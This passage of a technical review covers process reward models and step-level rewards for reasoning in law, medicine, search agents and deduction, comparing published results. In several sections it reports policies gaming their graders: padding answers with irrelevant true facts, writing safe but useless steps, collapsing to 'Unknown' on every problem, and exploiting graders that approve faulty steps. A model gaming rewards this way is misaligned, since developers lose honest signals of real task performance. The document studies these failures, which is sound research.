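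In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on questions from outside its training set, taken from Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from American mathematics competitions for school students. The PRM's top-ranked solution was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM's and 61.3% for a majority vote.

However, these exams are close to the training data, because some of the questions are mathematics, and physics and chemistry at this level mostly involve setting up and solving equations. The result suggests that the PRM had learned more than the quirks of one dataset, but it is weak evidence that the PRM would work in history or law.

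Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, ran a broader test on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with about 150 questions per subject. A small general-purpose model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a weighted majority vote picked the answer. Each solution counted in proportion to its grade, which was its lowest step score. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote and the change in percentage points from weighting it with two mathematical graders.

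| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

One question is worth about 0.7 points, so no gain in the last four rows exceeds about two questions. Weighted voting also hides some of the graders' mistakes because the final answer depends on many solutions. In best-of-N selection, which picks the single highest-scoring solution, the mathematical graders failed to beat a majority vote even in subjects close to mathematics, such as physics and chemistry.

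That conflicts with OpenAI's result, possibly because these two graders are far smaller than GPT-4, the model on which OpenAI built its PRM. GPT-4 already had a good deal of scientific knowledge. A grader without knowledge of contract law cannot easily spot false claims about it.

### Training one grader on fourteen subjects

Zeng's team then trained a grader, also called VersaPRM, on solutions from all 14 subjects. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, marked the first bad step in each of 84,098 solutions. Its instructions adapted OpenAI's three labels, so a step counted as bad if it was wrong, hard to verify or off topic.

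The new grader did better than the mathematical graders in every subject. In law, it improved on a majority vote by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The researchers also trained one version on the mathematics questions alone and another on a random mixture of the same size, to test whether the grader had merely become familiar with the format of the questions. The version trained on the mixture did better, even in mathematics.

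The researchers estimated that about three-quarters of the dataset was labelled correctly. They checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution had no bad step, but only 70% of the verdicts that it had one.

The labeller also saw the reference answer. When Zeng and colleagues removed both that answer and the definitions of the labels, agreement on the supposedly faultless solutions fell from 83% to 7%. The test does not show how much each change contributed, but if removing the answer caused most of the drop, the step labels have some of the same weaknesses as answer labels.

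The team also planted 73,829 errors in correct solutions, including false assumptions about the question. Adding them to the training data did not significantly improve the grader. That is disappointing for anyone hoping for an easy way to teach a grader about unsupported assumptions, but the test measured only whether the grader picked right answers.

### Judging whether a step follows from the last one

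*ContextPRM* (2025) used the same solutions but shifted the emphasis from whether a step is correct to whether it follows coherently from the step before. GPT-4o mini checked each pair of neighbouring steps and marked a step bad if it contained an error, misread the problem, committed a logical fallacy or led somewhere irrelevant. A true step could now be marked bad because it did not follow from the previous one.

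The researchers also reduced the grader's input. An ordinary PRM uses the question and every step so far, while ContextPRM uses only the question, the previous step and the current one. The idea is that a legal argument and a chemistry calculation share little vocabulary, but a gap between two neighbouring steps may look similar in both.

In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, the new grader improved on a majority vote by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. In mathematics it did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. The new labels and the shorter input each added only about half a point outside mathematics when used alone.

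The new labels were much stricter. They marked an error in 24.7% of the solutions that had none under VersaPRM's labels, and an earlier first error in 57% of the solutions that already had one. Some of the difference may come from the change of labelling model rather than the new definition. The better results suggest that at least some of the extra errors were real.

Showing the grader only two steps also has a drawback. For step 4 of the Marlow solution, "1928 minus 1890 is 38", the grader has the passage and Holt's birth year but not the step that introduced 1928. Rejecting step 4 is reasonable here, but the grader would still not have the source of that number if the passage had given the construction time and step 2 had correctly calculated 1928 from it. Arguments often rely on something established several steps earlier, and this design could penalise them for it.

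### When answer labels work as well

VersaPRM and ContextPRM both performed better than graders trained on mathematics, but this does not show that step labels caused the improvement. It could have come from training on questions about law and history, regardless of how they were labelled. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* by training outcome and process graders on the same 14 subjects.

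The study compared direct graders, which read a solution and output a score, with written graders, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. In mathematics, with OpenAI's human labels, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM, as earlier work had found. With the multi-subject data, these two direct graders performed about equally, the written PRM did worse, and the written ORM was the best of the four overall.

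This is compatible with VersaPRM's results, because Zeng's team compared its grader with mathematical PRMs and majority voting, not with an ORM trained on the same questions. Together, the two studies suggest that the variety of subjects helped a good deal and the step labels added little.

ContextPRM is harder to reconcile with the other results, because it achieved much better results from the same solutions by changing the step labels and the input. Its method was not among the four graders compared. Poor step labels may therefore have limited the PRMs' performance, and Lee and colleagues investigated both this explanation and the length of the solutions.

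### Label noise or long solutions

A system that judges a whole solution by its worst step is more likely to wrongly reject longer solutions. A grader that wrongly faults 3% of sound steps would fault 14% of sound five-step solutions and 60% of sound 30-step ones. Lee's team proved that, under certain assumptions about how step errors vary and correlate, a PRM's expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An ORM gives a single score, and its error has a limit that does not depend on length.

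The team then compared the average length of solutions in each subject with how much each grader improved on a majority vote. A negative correlation means the grader helped less in subjects with longer solutions.

| Grader | Correlation between length and improvement |
|---|---|
| Direct ORM | 0.32 |
| Direct PRM | −0.06 |
| Written ORM | 0.40 |
| Written PRM | −0.61 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the written PRM's correlation is that strong. Both PRMs became less accurate than the ORMs on longer solutions, but the direct PRM's near-zero correlation suggests that length does not explain why it helped more in some subjects than in others.

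Label noise better explains the direct PRM's results. The model's performance fell sharply when the researchers deliberately corrupted labels in OpenAI's mathematics data. About a quarter of the multi-subject solutions had wrong labels, so noise probably did some harm there too.

The written PRM handled the corrupted mathematics labels well, but filtering had removed many long solutions from its training data. Its training examples were assessments written by another model, and the researchers kept an assessment only if it agreed with the existing step labels. Long solutions offer more chances to disagree, so many were removed. The filter left 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the written ORM. The written PRM did worst in subjects where the filter had most distorted the lengths of the training solutions. The researchers tried to correct the lengths with better labels and a looser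 filter, but neither did much to correct them or improve the results. The distorted lengths are therefore a plausible but not established explanation for the PRM's weaker results.

ContextPRM changed the labels and shortened the input, and most of the gain appeared only when it did both, so its results are inconclusive on this question.

All these comparisons rewarded graders for identifying right answers, which puts PRMs at a disadvantage on solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Such solutions made up 15.3% of ProcessBench, and Lee and colleagues found that PRMs did particularly badly on them. They treat these solutions as recoveries from an earlier mistake. Some are, but others reach the right answer by luck, like the face-mask solution, and a grader should reject those.

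Length is also less of a problem when penalties apply to single sentences than when a system combines all the scores into one verdict. If a training rule like FaithRL's acts on each sentence separately, a grader with a 3% false-alarm rate wrongly penalises 3% of sound sentences, however many there are.

### Medicine and law

Lee's team also tried its four graders on medical questions from MedQA and legal questions from LEXam, using solutions from two fairly small models, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma 2 9B. The written graders clearly beat the direct ones. The written ORM did better than the written PRM on SmolLM3-3B's solutions and about as well on Gemma 2 9B's.

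These results are weak evidence for professional use. The graders were trained on MMLU-Pro solutions labelled by a language model rather than by doctors or lawyers. The hand check of those labels relied on the judgement of the researchers who built VersaPRM. Expert labels would be a better standard, but they are expensive.

A doctor may also care less about exam answers than about whether a grader detects a symptom in the model's reasoning that is not in the patient's record. This requires comparing each step with a document, which none of these graders learned to do.

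### Grading searches for logic and evidence

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) built a grader for models that look up documents as they reason. At each step, the model reasons and then either searches Wikipedia or answers. The grader checks whether the step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it.

The researchers sampled 31,728 attempts at 2,000 questions, most of which require several searches, to create training data. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, labelled each step good or bad. The researchers instructed it to label steps bad by default and not to rely on its own knowledge, so a claim that did not appear in the documents counted as a hallucination. They then trained a smaller model to write a short explanation followed by a label. Unlike most PRM training sets, this one keeps the steps after an error, because a model can recover from a bad search by trying a better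 one.

The grader then helps to choose pairs of steps for training. From the same starting point, the policy tries several next steps and follows them to see what answers they reach. Each step gets the value

$$V = \bar{Q} + 0.3\,\hat{r}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ reflects the quality of the answers that follow, reduced by 10% for each level of depth, and $\hat{r}$ is 1 if the grader approves the step and 0 if it does not. The table applies this to the Marlow question, assuming that the model can search for more information. For simplicity, each step leads to a single outcome.

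| Next step | Value from the answer | Grader's mark | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the date work began, then answer 38 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Assume three years of building, then answer 38 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Stop and report that the date is missing | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The grader puts the search above the guess, which would otherwise rank higher because it reaches the answer sooner. The accurate report of a missing date still ranks low because the answer counts for more than the grader's mark.

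The policy learns from each pair through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(s^+)}{\pi_0(s^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s^-)}{\pi_0(s^-)}\right)$$

Here $s^+$ is the preferred step and $s^-$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the current policy gives a step, $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the preferred step becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

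The main version of the method also discards pairs whose answers are similar in quality. If the search and the guess both led to 38, this filter would apparently remove the pair, even though it is a very clear example of the value of evidence. Keeping all the pairs made little difference to average accuracy.

Kim and colleagues used 1,500 questions to measure how often right answers followed a flawed step. The most useful comparison is with the version in the second row of the table, because it used the same attempts but ranked steps by their answers alone.

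| Training method | Right answers | Right answers with a flawed earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 474 | 26.8% |
| PRO-Step without the grader | 447 | 40.3% |
| Search-R1, rewarded for answers | 439 | 33.3% |
| StepSearch, with step rewards | 457 | 33.0% |
| ReasonRAG, with step rewards | 430 | 21.6% |

The grader reduced flawed reasoning behind right answers by a third and slightly increased the number of right answers. This is some of the best evidence outside mathematics that step feedback can do both. ReasonRAG had a lower rate of flawed steps, though that difference could be due to chance, and it had fewer right answers.

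These findings call for caution because QwQ-32B labelled the training data and also judged the results by the same rules, so the policy may partly have learned that model's preferences. Flawed steps could also include vague or repeated searches, not just unsupported claims.

The labels were least reliable for steps of pure reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 steps, Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for pure reasoning, which is barely better than chance. Reasoning steps made up just 0.5% of the training data, so the poor labels probably did little harm here, but similar labels would be a serious problem for a model that reasons at length between searches.

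The grader improved accuracy slightly. Exact matches with the reference answer averaged 34.5% over five sets of questions, compared with 32.7% without it. The result also depended on the weight in the formula. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 31.4%, lower than without the grader, while a weight of 1 gave 33.4%. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the gain may be due to a lucky choice of weight.

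Kim's team also tested whether existing graders could do this. They sampled 128 attempts at each question and measured how much the selected answer overlapped with the reference. For the two graders, they selected the answer by weighted voting.

| Selection method | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.2 | 54.6 | 43.9 |
| VersaPRM | 49.5 | 53.9 | 43.4 |
| PRO-Step's grader | 50.8 | 59.5 | 46.5 |

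VersaPRM was no better than a majority vote, although it was trained on 14 subjects. In best-of-N selection, both it and a mathematical PRM got worse as the number of attempts grew, probably because they do not check attempts against the documents, and a larger pool contains more plausible attempts that the documents do not support.

### Rewards for useful facts and actions

Other methods for search agents reward steps without checking whether they are supported. *SIGHT* (2026), for example, describes a bonus of 0.2 if the evidence an agent has collected contains the reference answer, even if the agent's final answer is wrong. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) estimates the value of each fact.

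Its agent, FactAgent, searches for documents, records facts from them in a list and then answers from the list. The training program groups facts that have the same meaning and compares the attempts that recorded them. If a fact appears in $N$ attempts and $S$ of those attempts succeed, its value is

$$V = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \text{average success rate of the group}$$

The added constants stop a single lucky attempt from giving a fact an extreme value. Recording facts with positive values earns a reward, and a fifth of that reward goes to the search that found them.

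In the Marlow case, one attempt in four reaches 38. If all four attempts record that the bridge opened in 1931, that fact has a value of 1.5/5 − 0.25, or 0.05. If only the successful attempt records the invented claim that construction took three years, that claim has a value of 1.5/2 − 0.25, or 0.50, ten times that of the real fact. The agent is supposed to record only what it has read, but the reward has no term that checks this.

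The method helps agents find answers. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, FactAgent averaged 51.2% accuracy on seven sets of questions, compared with 48.0% for the best alternative. Accuracy fell to 40.5% without the fact rewards, but this drop overstates how much they matter. FactAgent keeps only its list of recorded facts and its latest search result, so it is at a particular disadvantage if it never learns to record facts. Search-R1, which keeps its full history, reached 43.2% with answer rewards alone.

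Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, used an even simpler reward for agents in a text-based household game and a simulated online shop. Their method, DM-PRM, asks a separate model one yes-or-no question about each step: did it make progress towards completing the task? If the model gives "yes" a probability $p$, the step's credit is

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

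where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all steps in the group. Training adds this credit, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual advantage.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the method raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in the household game and from 59.1% to 72.2% in the shop. Gains were smaller, about two to six points, with algorithms that already assigned different credit to different steps. The method worked early in training, when every attempt at many tasks failed and answer rewards gave no information about which actions were useful. Scoring cost less than $20 per run in the household game.

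Even this general method needed adjustment, because comparing every step with the group average taught the shopping agent to keep browsing and buy less. An untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so purchases scored badly and searches scored well. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same type, such as purchases with purchases and searches with searches.

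FactAgent rewards facts and DM-PRM rewards actions for being useful, whether or not they are supported. Both methods would reward the three-year guess highly because it leads straight to the reference answer. Their good results show that step feedback can teach an agent to search and act more effectively, but they are not evidence that it reduces unsupported claims. A developer could ask DM-PRM's model whether the passage establishes each step, but the published experiments did not test this.

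### A negative result on deduction

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) studies problems where the main concern is unsupported conclusions. The question contains every premise, and the model should answer only if the conclusion follows from those premises.

In one task, GraphLA, the model has to work out the price of a restaurant dish by following a chain of statements about prices. For example, a crab cake might cost $17, and two beef burritos might cost $12 less than two crab cakes. In half the problems, the researchers removed a link in the chain, so the right response is "Unknown". In the other task, GraphLI, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules and facts about students.

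Three small models, with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, could hardly solve the harder GraphLA problems before training. After GRPO training, all three answered "Unknown" every time, which scored 50% because half the problems had no answer. Rewarding a model for admitting that information is missing can therefore lead it to give that response to every problem, if it almost never earns a reward any other way. Gui and colleagues also rewarded "I don't know", but their models could already answer many of the questions.

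Liu's team looked for a way out through process rewards and tried a wide range of designs:

- It split the reasoning into steps at sentence endings, at line breaks or with explicit tags.
- It rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, or combined the two rewards with different weights.
- It graded steps with a language model, by comparing intermediate values with the correct ones, or by measuring how uncertain the policy was.

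None of these designs gave the models a useful learning signal on either task. The researchers also found that even a plausible process reward was highly specific to its task, so one that suited the price problems could be quite different from one that suited the logic problems.

This result deserves considerable weight because deduction should be a favourable case for step feedback. A program can have access to every premise and the correct value at every step, so label noise cannot easily explain why rewards based on exact values failed. The result also suggests that published work may overstate the benefits of process rewards, since teams have less reason to report those that had no effect.

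The report of the failure is brief, however, and gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the process rewards had a small effect or none, or how thoroughly the team tuned each version. The models were also very small. GraphLA is algebra expressed in words, so the result is not purely about fields outside mathematics.

The methods that worked offer a clue about what went wrong. The table shows accuracy on GraphLA separately for problems with and without an answer.

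| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B: answerable / unanswerable | Qwen3-1.7B: answerable / unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| GRPO on easier problems first | 99.0% / 89.2% | 94.9% / 99.3% |
| GRPO with a correct solution in every group | 39.4% / 91.9% | 99.3% / 99.3% |

Both successful methods gave the model examples of complete, correct reasoning, either by starting with problems it could solve or by adding a worked solution to each group of attempts. The models' main difficulty may have been that they almost never produced a completely sound chain of reasoning. A penalty cannot supply good steps that the model never tries, which is why FaithRL also generates new endings.

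DM-PRM is an exception, because it helped a similarly small model when every attempt failed. This may be because a household task gives visible signs of progress, such as an opened fridge or a potato in hand, and even a poor policy reaches some of these by chance. A chain of 14 deductions offers fewer chances to make progress by accident. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The claim that process rewards are task-specific fits the other studies well. PRO-Step needed rules about searches and documents, ContextPRM improved results in the humanities but worsened them in mathematics, and DM-PRM needed a new question and a different comparison for each environment.

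### What mathematics supplies

Reasoning steps are easier to grade in mathematics mainly because people largely agree about the premises. A school algebra problem contains all the facts its solution needs, and nobody disputes the rules for rearranging an equation. The answer to a legal question may depend on which country's law applies, which precedents still hold and how much the reader already knows. Someone has to settle which premises a step may rely on before a grader can decide whether the step is supported.

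Retrieval tasks restore some of this agreement. PRO-Step, FSPO and FaithRL check steps against given documents, which set the premises much as a problem's wording does in mathematics. A hospital could similarly check each step against the patient's record and a set of clinical guidelines, although it would have to keep the guidelines up to date.

A competent reader or a program can usually verify a line of algebra in seconds. But checking whether a study supports a medical claim may mean reading the whole study and knowing about others that contradict it, and even then specialists may disagree.

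In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, though less reliably than early researchers assumed. In a multiple-choice law question, however, a model can cite a nonexistent case and still choose the right option. Even random guessing among ten options is right 10% of the time. Answer labels are therefore least informative about the reasoning in fields such as law, where developers would most like to avoid paying for step labels.

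Process rewards failed on Liu's price problems even though those problems have all three features. Agreed premises and easy checks make it possible to grade a step accurately, but the policy must also produce enough good steps for the grades to reinforce.

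## How penalties on steps misfire

A policy can improve its step grades without reasoning any better. It may write only steps that nobody would dispute, or write false steps that the grader scores highly. It may also stop trying out ideas, or rely on an assumption it never writes down.

### Safe steps that go nowhere

The easiest way for a model to avoid a penalty for unsupported steps is to write steps that need very little support. On the Marlow question, it could keep restating the two dates from the passage.

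OpenAI saw something similar without penalising anything. In the first phase of labelling for PRM800K, each solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Lightman and colleagues report that this often made solutions stall in endless runs of neutral steps.

The best measurements of the same effect after training come from research on factuality, where a program splits a model's answer into single claims and checks each one against documents or search results. In most of these studies, the program checks the final answer but not the chain of thought, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning steps.

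Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave an answer one point only if all its claims were supported, then deducted up to 0.2 for thin content. This reward favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims earns the point 36% of the time, and one with five claims earns it 77% of the time. Even after the full deduction for thin content, the shorter answer has the higher expected reward (0.57 against 0.36).

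The table shows what happened to two models. Multiplying the number of claims by the share with support gives the last column.

| Model and task | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a passage | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, other long answers | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
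| MiMo-7B, questions about a passage | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% → 94% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, other long answers | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but in five of the six the models stated fewer true facts. The exception is Qwen3-4B's biographies, where most of the original claims were false and training mainly removed those.

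Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model's answer made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy. When they instead rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, the number of claims did not meaningfully increase.

Researchers at Meta found that a model can also pad its answers with irrelevant facts. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model had to explain who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their eventual reward for an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$ was

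$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

where $J$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The next table shows averages over six sets of questions for an 8-billion-parameter model. In the last column, a separate judge compared each answer with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to untrained model |
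|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers, probably because adding 1 to the number of claims, $T$, favours longer ones. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, while an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.95. The answers instead became less relevant, and rewarding detail made this worse. Adding the relevance term fixed the problem and lowered precision by less than two points.

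In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods, including Meta's, and none improved substantially on the untrained model. This is weak evidence against Meta's method, because they trained with it for about a tenth as long as its developers had. Another method, FAITH (unrelated to FaithRL), had the highest precision of all, so a developer who looked only at precision would have chosen it. But the model trained with FAITH gave one-word answers, and its average biography fell from 27.6 claims to 0.6.

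Amatya and colleagues also found that Meta's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance term. About 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward contained such a claim, but the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, so the reward may not have been the cause.

Two other remedies deal with the missing facts directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model both for being truthful and for covering facts that the original model reliably knew. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) builds its training examples by removing as few low-confidence details as possible to reach a chosen level of accuracy. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none of the outputs from the alternatives.

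For reasoning steps, a similar remedy would give no reward to a step that is true but useless, which OpenAI's labellers would mark neutral. Counting neutral steps as positive worked well for ranking finished solutions, but in training it would reward a model for adding steps that make no progress. FaithRL's information-gain penalty reduces the reward for repetition, but a new, irrelevant sentence from the passage would still receive the full reward.

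### Plausible steps that are wrong

One of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs was that a policy learns to exploit their mistakes. The most dangerous mistakes are high scores for wrong steps, because training then makes those steps more common.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues measured these mistakes on PRMBench in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). A language model wrote the benchmark's faulty steps and people verified them, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM approved 69.3% of faulty steps and rejected only 4.3% of sound ones. GPT-4o approved about 42% of the faulty steps. This bias towards approving steps is common but not universal, since the grader GenPRM approved only 26% of faulty steps but rejected 48% of sound ones.

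Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias to unbalanced training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are. First-error labelling adds to the imbalance, because a solution that first goes wrong at step 8 supplies seven good labels and one bad one. Standard training scores each step separately, so a grader can do fairly well by approving most steps. This explanation is plausible, but the Qwen grader learned from different labels, so the PRM800K figures do not directly explain its bias.

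Their correction, PRISM, trains the grader on pairs of steps that follow the same text. If $r^+$ is the grader's score for the good step and $r^-$ its score for the bad one, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. The grader cannot reduce this loss by scoring everything highly, because only the difference counts.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as bad next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000. In the Marlow solution, "1928 minus 1890 is 38" would rightly count as a bad step if it came straight after the opening date, because nothing has introduced 1928 yet. But "Holt was born in 1890" is also a later step, and the passage supports it wherever it appears. Some of the extra pairs therefore train the grader to reject supported steps because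 they come early.

| Grader | Faulty steps approved | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Standard training with extra examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairs without the extra examples | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how a developer uses the grader. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in best-of-N selection, wrongly approving bad solutions limits accuracy however many solutions the model writes. If a share $p$ of solutions is good, and the grader approves every good solution and a share $\alpha$ of bad ones, accuracy approaches

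$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.3$, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.69 to 0.47 raises this limit from 38% to 48%. Wrongly rejecting good solutions only means the model has to write more solutions.

That reasoning does not fully apply to penalties, because penalising a sound step trains the model to produce it less often, rather than just discarding it. Suppose 90 of every 100 steps are sound. At the rates in the table, the original grader would reject about seven steps, including four sound ones, while PRISM would reject about 17, including 11 sound ones. PRISM would catch more faulty steps, but a larger share of its penalties would be mistakes.

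The results from reinforcement learning were mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the original grader. The PRISM policy also did better on AMC problems and slightly better on MATH-500, but slightly worse on two other sets. Neither policy solved any AIME problems. These figures compare two PRMs, so they do not show whether either is better than checking only the final answer.

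A developer can also leave the grader alone and limit the influence of its scores. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a model had to find the largest possible value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4. The true maximum is about 0.81. The rest of the solution was orderly, and it got a step score of 0.736 despite the unsupported assumption.

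The PROGRS method takes the average step score of the wrong-answer attempts and subtracts it from each attempt's score. The average here was 0.643, so the solution's bonus fell to 0.093. Wrong-answer attempts can still rank above or below each other, but as a group they gain nothing from sounding good. PROGRS also lowers an attempt's score if the grader's confidence changes sharply between neighbouring steps. It then multiplies the result by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual advantage from the answer.

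The table shows the percentage of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved.

| Training method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, 8 attempts per problem | 68.4 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Answers only, 16 attempts per problem | 69.7 | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| PROGRS, 8 attempts per problem | 74.9 | 59.0 | 35.1 |
| PROGRS without the subtraction | 67.8 | 54.0 | 30.8 |

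On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, using step scores without the subtraction worked no better than using no step scores. The full method improved all three results, but running the process reward model (PRM) adds computation to training. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the full method beat answer-only training on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench but did worse on AMC 2023, where it scored 57% and the best answer-only policy scored 66%.

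PROGRS is much less suited to unsupported steps behind right answers. Suppose the grader gives 0.95 to the Marlow attempt that reports the missing date, 0.60 to the two-year guess and 0.55 to the attempt that starts work in 1931. Their average is 0.70, so the accurate report gets a bonus of 0.25 and the other two get small deductions. But attempts with right answers keep their full scores, so if the three-year guess also scores 0.60, it gets a larger bonus than the accurate report, in addition to its advantage for reaching 38.

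Subtracting an average among right-answer attempts as well would favour sound solutions over lucky ones, but Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report that this reduced performance in preliminary experiments. They wanted more right answers, however, and a developer who cares more about whether steps are supported might accept the lower performance.

### Guesses and retractions

OpenAI's labellers stopped at the first bad step partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. This was also reasonable for models that rarely corrected their own mistakes, since most of what followed an error was wrong too. But when a modern reasoning model corrects itself, first-error labelling either leaves the correction unlabelled or counts it as part of a failed solution.

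Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with right answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM rated the solutions correct.

| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

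A policy trained with the last two graders would often lose reward for successfully correcting a mistake. It might learn to make fewer mistakes, but it might also learn to continue without acknowledging the ones it makes.

That would be harmful, because models are often good at recovering. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open models had all solved, cut off each model's reasoning partway through and inserted a disruption, such as a wrong step or an invented fact. The model then continued eight times, and counted as having recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

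Most models recovered from the inserted text almost every time. In one case, the inserted text was a claim that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the question. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps were inserted, with some of the model's own reasoning between the steps. For seven of the nine models, an invented fact made the reasoning only 11% to 22% longer.

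Expressions of doubt seem to help models reason accurately. They made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning and became more common after most disruptions. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a more confident style without changing its content, they fell to about 8% of the sentences that followed, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. A grader that penalises expressions of doubt because no source supports them could have a similar effect.

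However, the tests made recovery easier, because the models had already solved every problem and the inserted facts were false enough to cause trouble. By contrast, nothing in the Marlow passage contradicts a three-year building time, so a model might never question it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) also found that models struggled to recover from unhelpful thoughts inserted into their reasoning, and that larger models were not reliably better at recovering.

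One remedy is to keep labelling steps after the first error. Yang and colleagues had a language model mark a later step wrong if it built on the error, and correct if it fixed the error or started a sound new approach. Their grader reached an F1 score of 82.8 on individual steps, compared with 76.8 for the best existing grader. It also selected correct answers more often on MATH-500 (81.6% against 77.8%). They used the grader to select solutions and steps, not to train a policy.

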